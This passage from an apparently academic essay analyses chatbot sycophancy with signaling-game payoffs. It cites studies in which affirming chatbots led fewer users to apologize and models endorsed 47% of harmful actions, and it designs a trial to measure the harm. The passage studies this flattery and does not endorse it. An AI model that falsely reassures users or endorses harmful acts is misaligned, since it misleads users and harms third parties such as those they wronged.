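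Longer use could make the harm larger or smaller. Affirmation may weaken friendships, as in the three-week trial, but people may also learn to discount it. In Bo and colleagues' study, flattery held back students' beliefs much less if they were heavy chatbot users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot moderated people's choices more if they used AI at least weekly. Frequent users may differ in other ways, so neither result shows that experience protects users.

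Rare but serious harm may also barely change an average. Suppose flattery seriously harmed one user in 10,000. The affirming group in the three-week trial had about 340 people, so it would almost certainly have included nobody harmed in this way. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, which would mean 90,000 such cases.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

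A signaling game with one sender and one receiver has no payoff for anyone else. When a chatbot wrongly assures someone that they behaved well, the person they quarreled with may be harmed. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had read or heard criticism apologized or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those whom the AI had affirmed. They also gave the 11 models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, which leaves the user both pleased and better off if nobody finds out. The models endorsed 47% of the actions on average.

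Suppose a user has hurt a friend and would apologize if they knew they were in the wrong, because they think it is the decent thing to do. Apologizing is unpleasant, so the user's welfare would be 4, and the friend's would be 6. Letting the matter drop gives the user 5 and the friend 0. The chatbot says the user did nothing wrong, and the user lets it drop. Compared with full information, the user gains 1 in welfare and is happier too, while the friend loses 6. The answer misleads the user, but it does not meet Skyrms's harm clause on either kind of payoff.

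Payoffs based on what the user would choose if they knew the facts, rather than on the thumbs-up, can include this harm, which a narrow measure of the user's own interests leaves out. If the user gives the friend's payoff half the weight of their own, apologizing is worth 4 + 3 = 7 to them and letting the matter drop is worth 5. The false reassurance then lowers the user's payoff by 2, and it counts as deception if the chatbot benefits. Sen called acting on principle against one's own welfare "commitment", and it was one of his reasons for rejecting a single preference ranking.

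Even then, the friend's loss of 6 counts only as a loss of 2 for the user. The chatbot sent the friend no signal, so it did not deceive them. A modeler could still add a payoff for the friend and extend the harm clause to anyone the receiver's act affects, but it seems clearer to report the friend's harm separately than to make the verdict on deception depend on it. The payoffs would also change if the friendship ended, because the flattery would then leave the user worse off too.

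Some of the harm may be to users' other relationships. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants who had one conversation with an affirming chatbot were more likely than those who talked to a neutral one to feel that they had talked their problem through enough. In the long trial, the affirming chatbot's advice was also more self-focused. None of the experimenters asked participants' friends, partners or relatives what happened next.

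### A trial that could settle the question

A better experiment would record both how participants rate the advice and how their decisions turn out. Participants would bring a real decision whose outcome becomes clear within a few months, such as a job application or a course project. Independent experts would assess each plan before the participant talked to anyone, so that researchers could distinguish false agreement from deserved agreement. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to a corrective chatbot, an equally warm ordinary one, or no chatbot. Comparing the ordinary chatbot with the corrective one would measure losses relative to honest advice, and comparing it with no chatbot would test whether flattering advice is better than nothing.

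Each participant would rate the answers at the time. Months later, someone else would record how the decision turned out. After learning what the experts had thought, the participant would say whether they regretted relying on the advice. With consent, the researchers could also ask other people the decision affected.

The important comparison is between the three records for users whose plans had a flaw. If these users liked the agreement but did worse because of it and regretted it once they knew, the thumbs-up would be a poor guide even to what they wanted, and their informed preferences would agree with their interests. If they did worse and still said they were glad of the encouragement, preferences and interests would really conflict. If they did no worse than users who heard about the flaw, the choice between the two kinds of payoff would make little difference in practice.

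Such a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction. If only a third of participants arrive with a flawed plan, it would need 1,200 in each group, or 3,600 across all three.

An experiment to test whether false agreement leaves users worse off would not have to expose anyone to more flattery than they already get. One group would use the kind of chatbot now on sale, and nobody would use a chatbot instructed to flatter.
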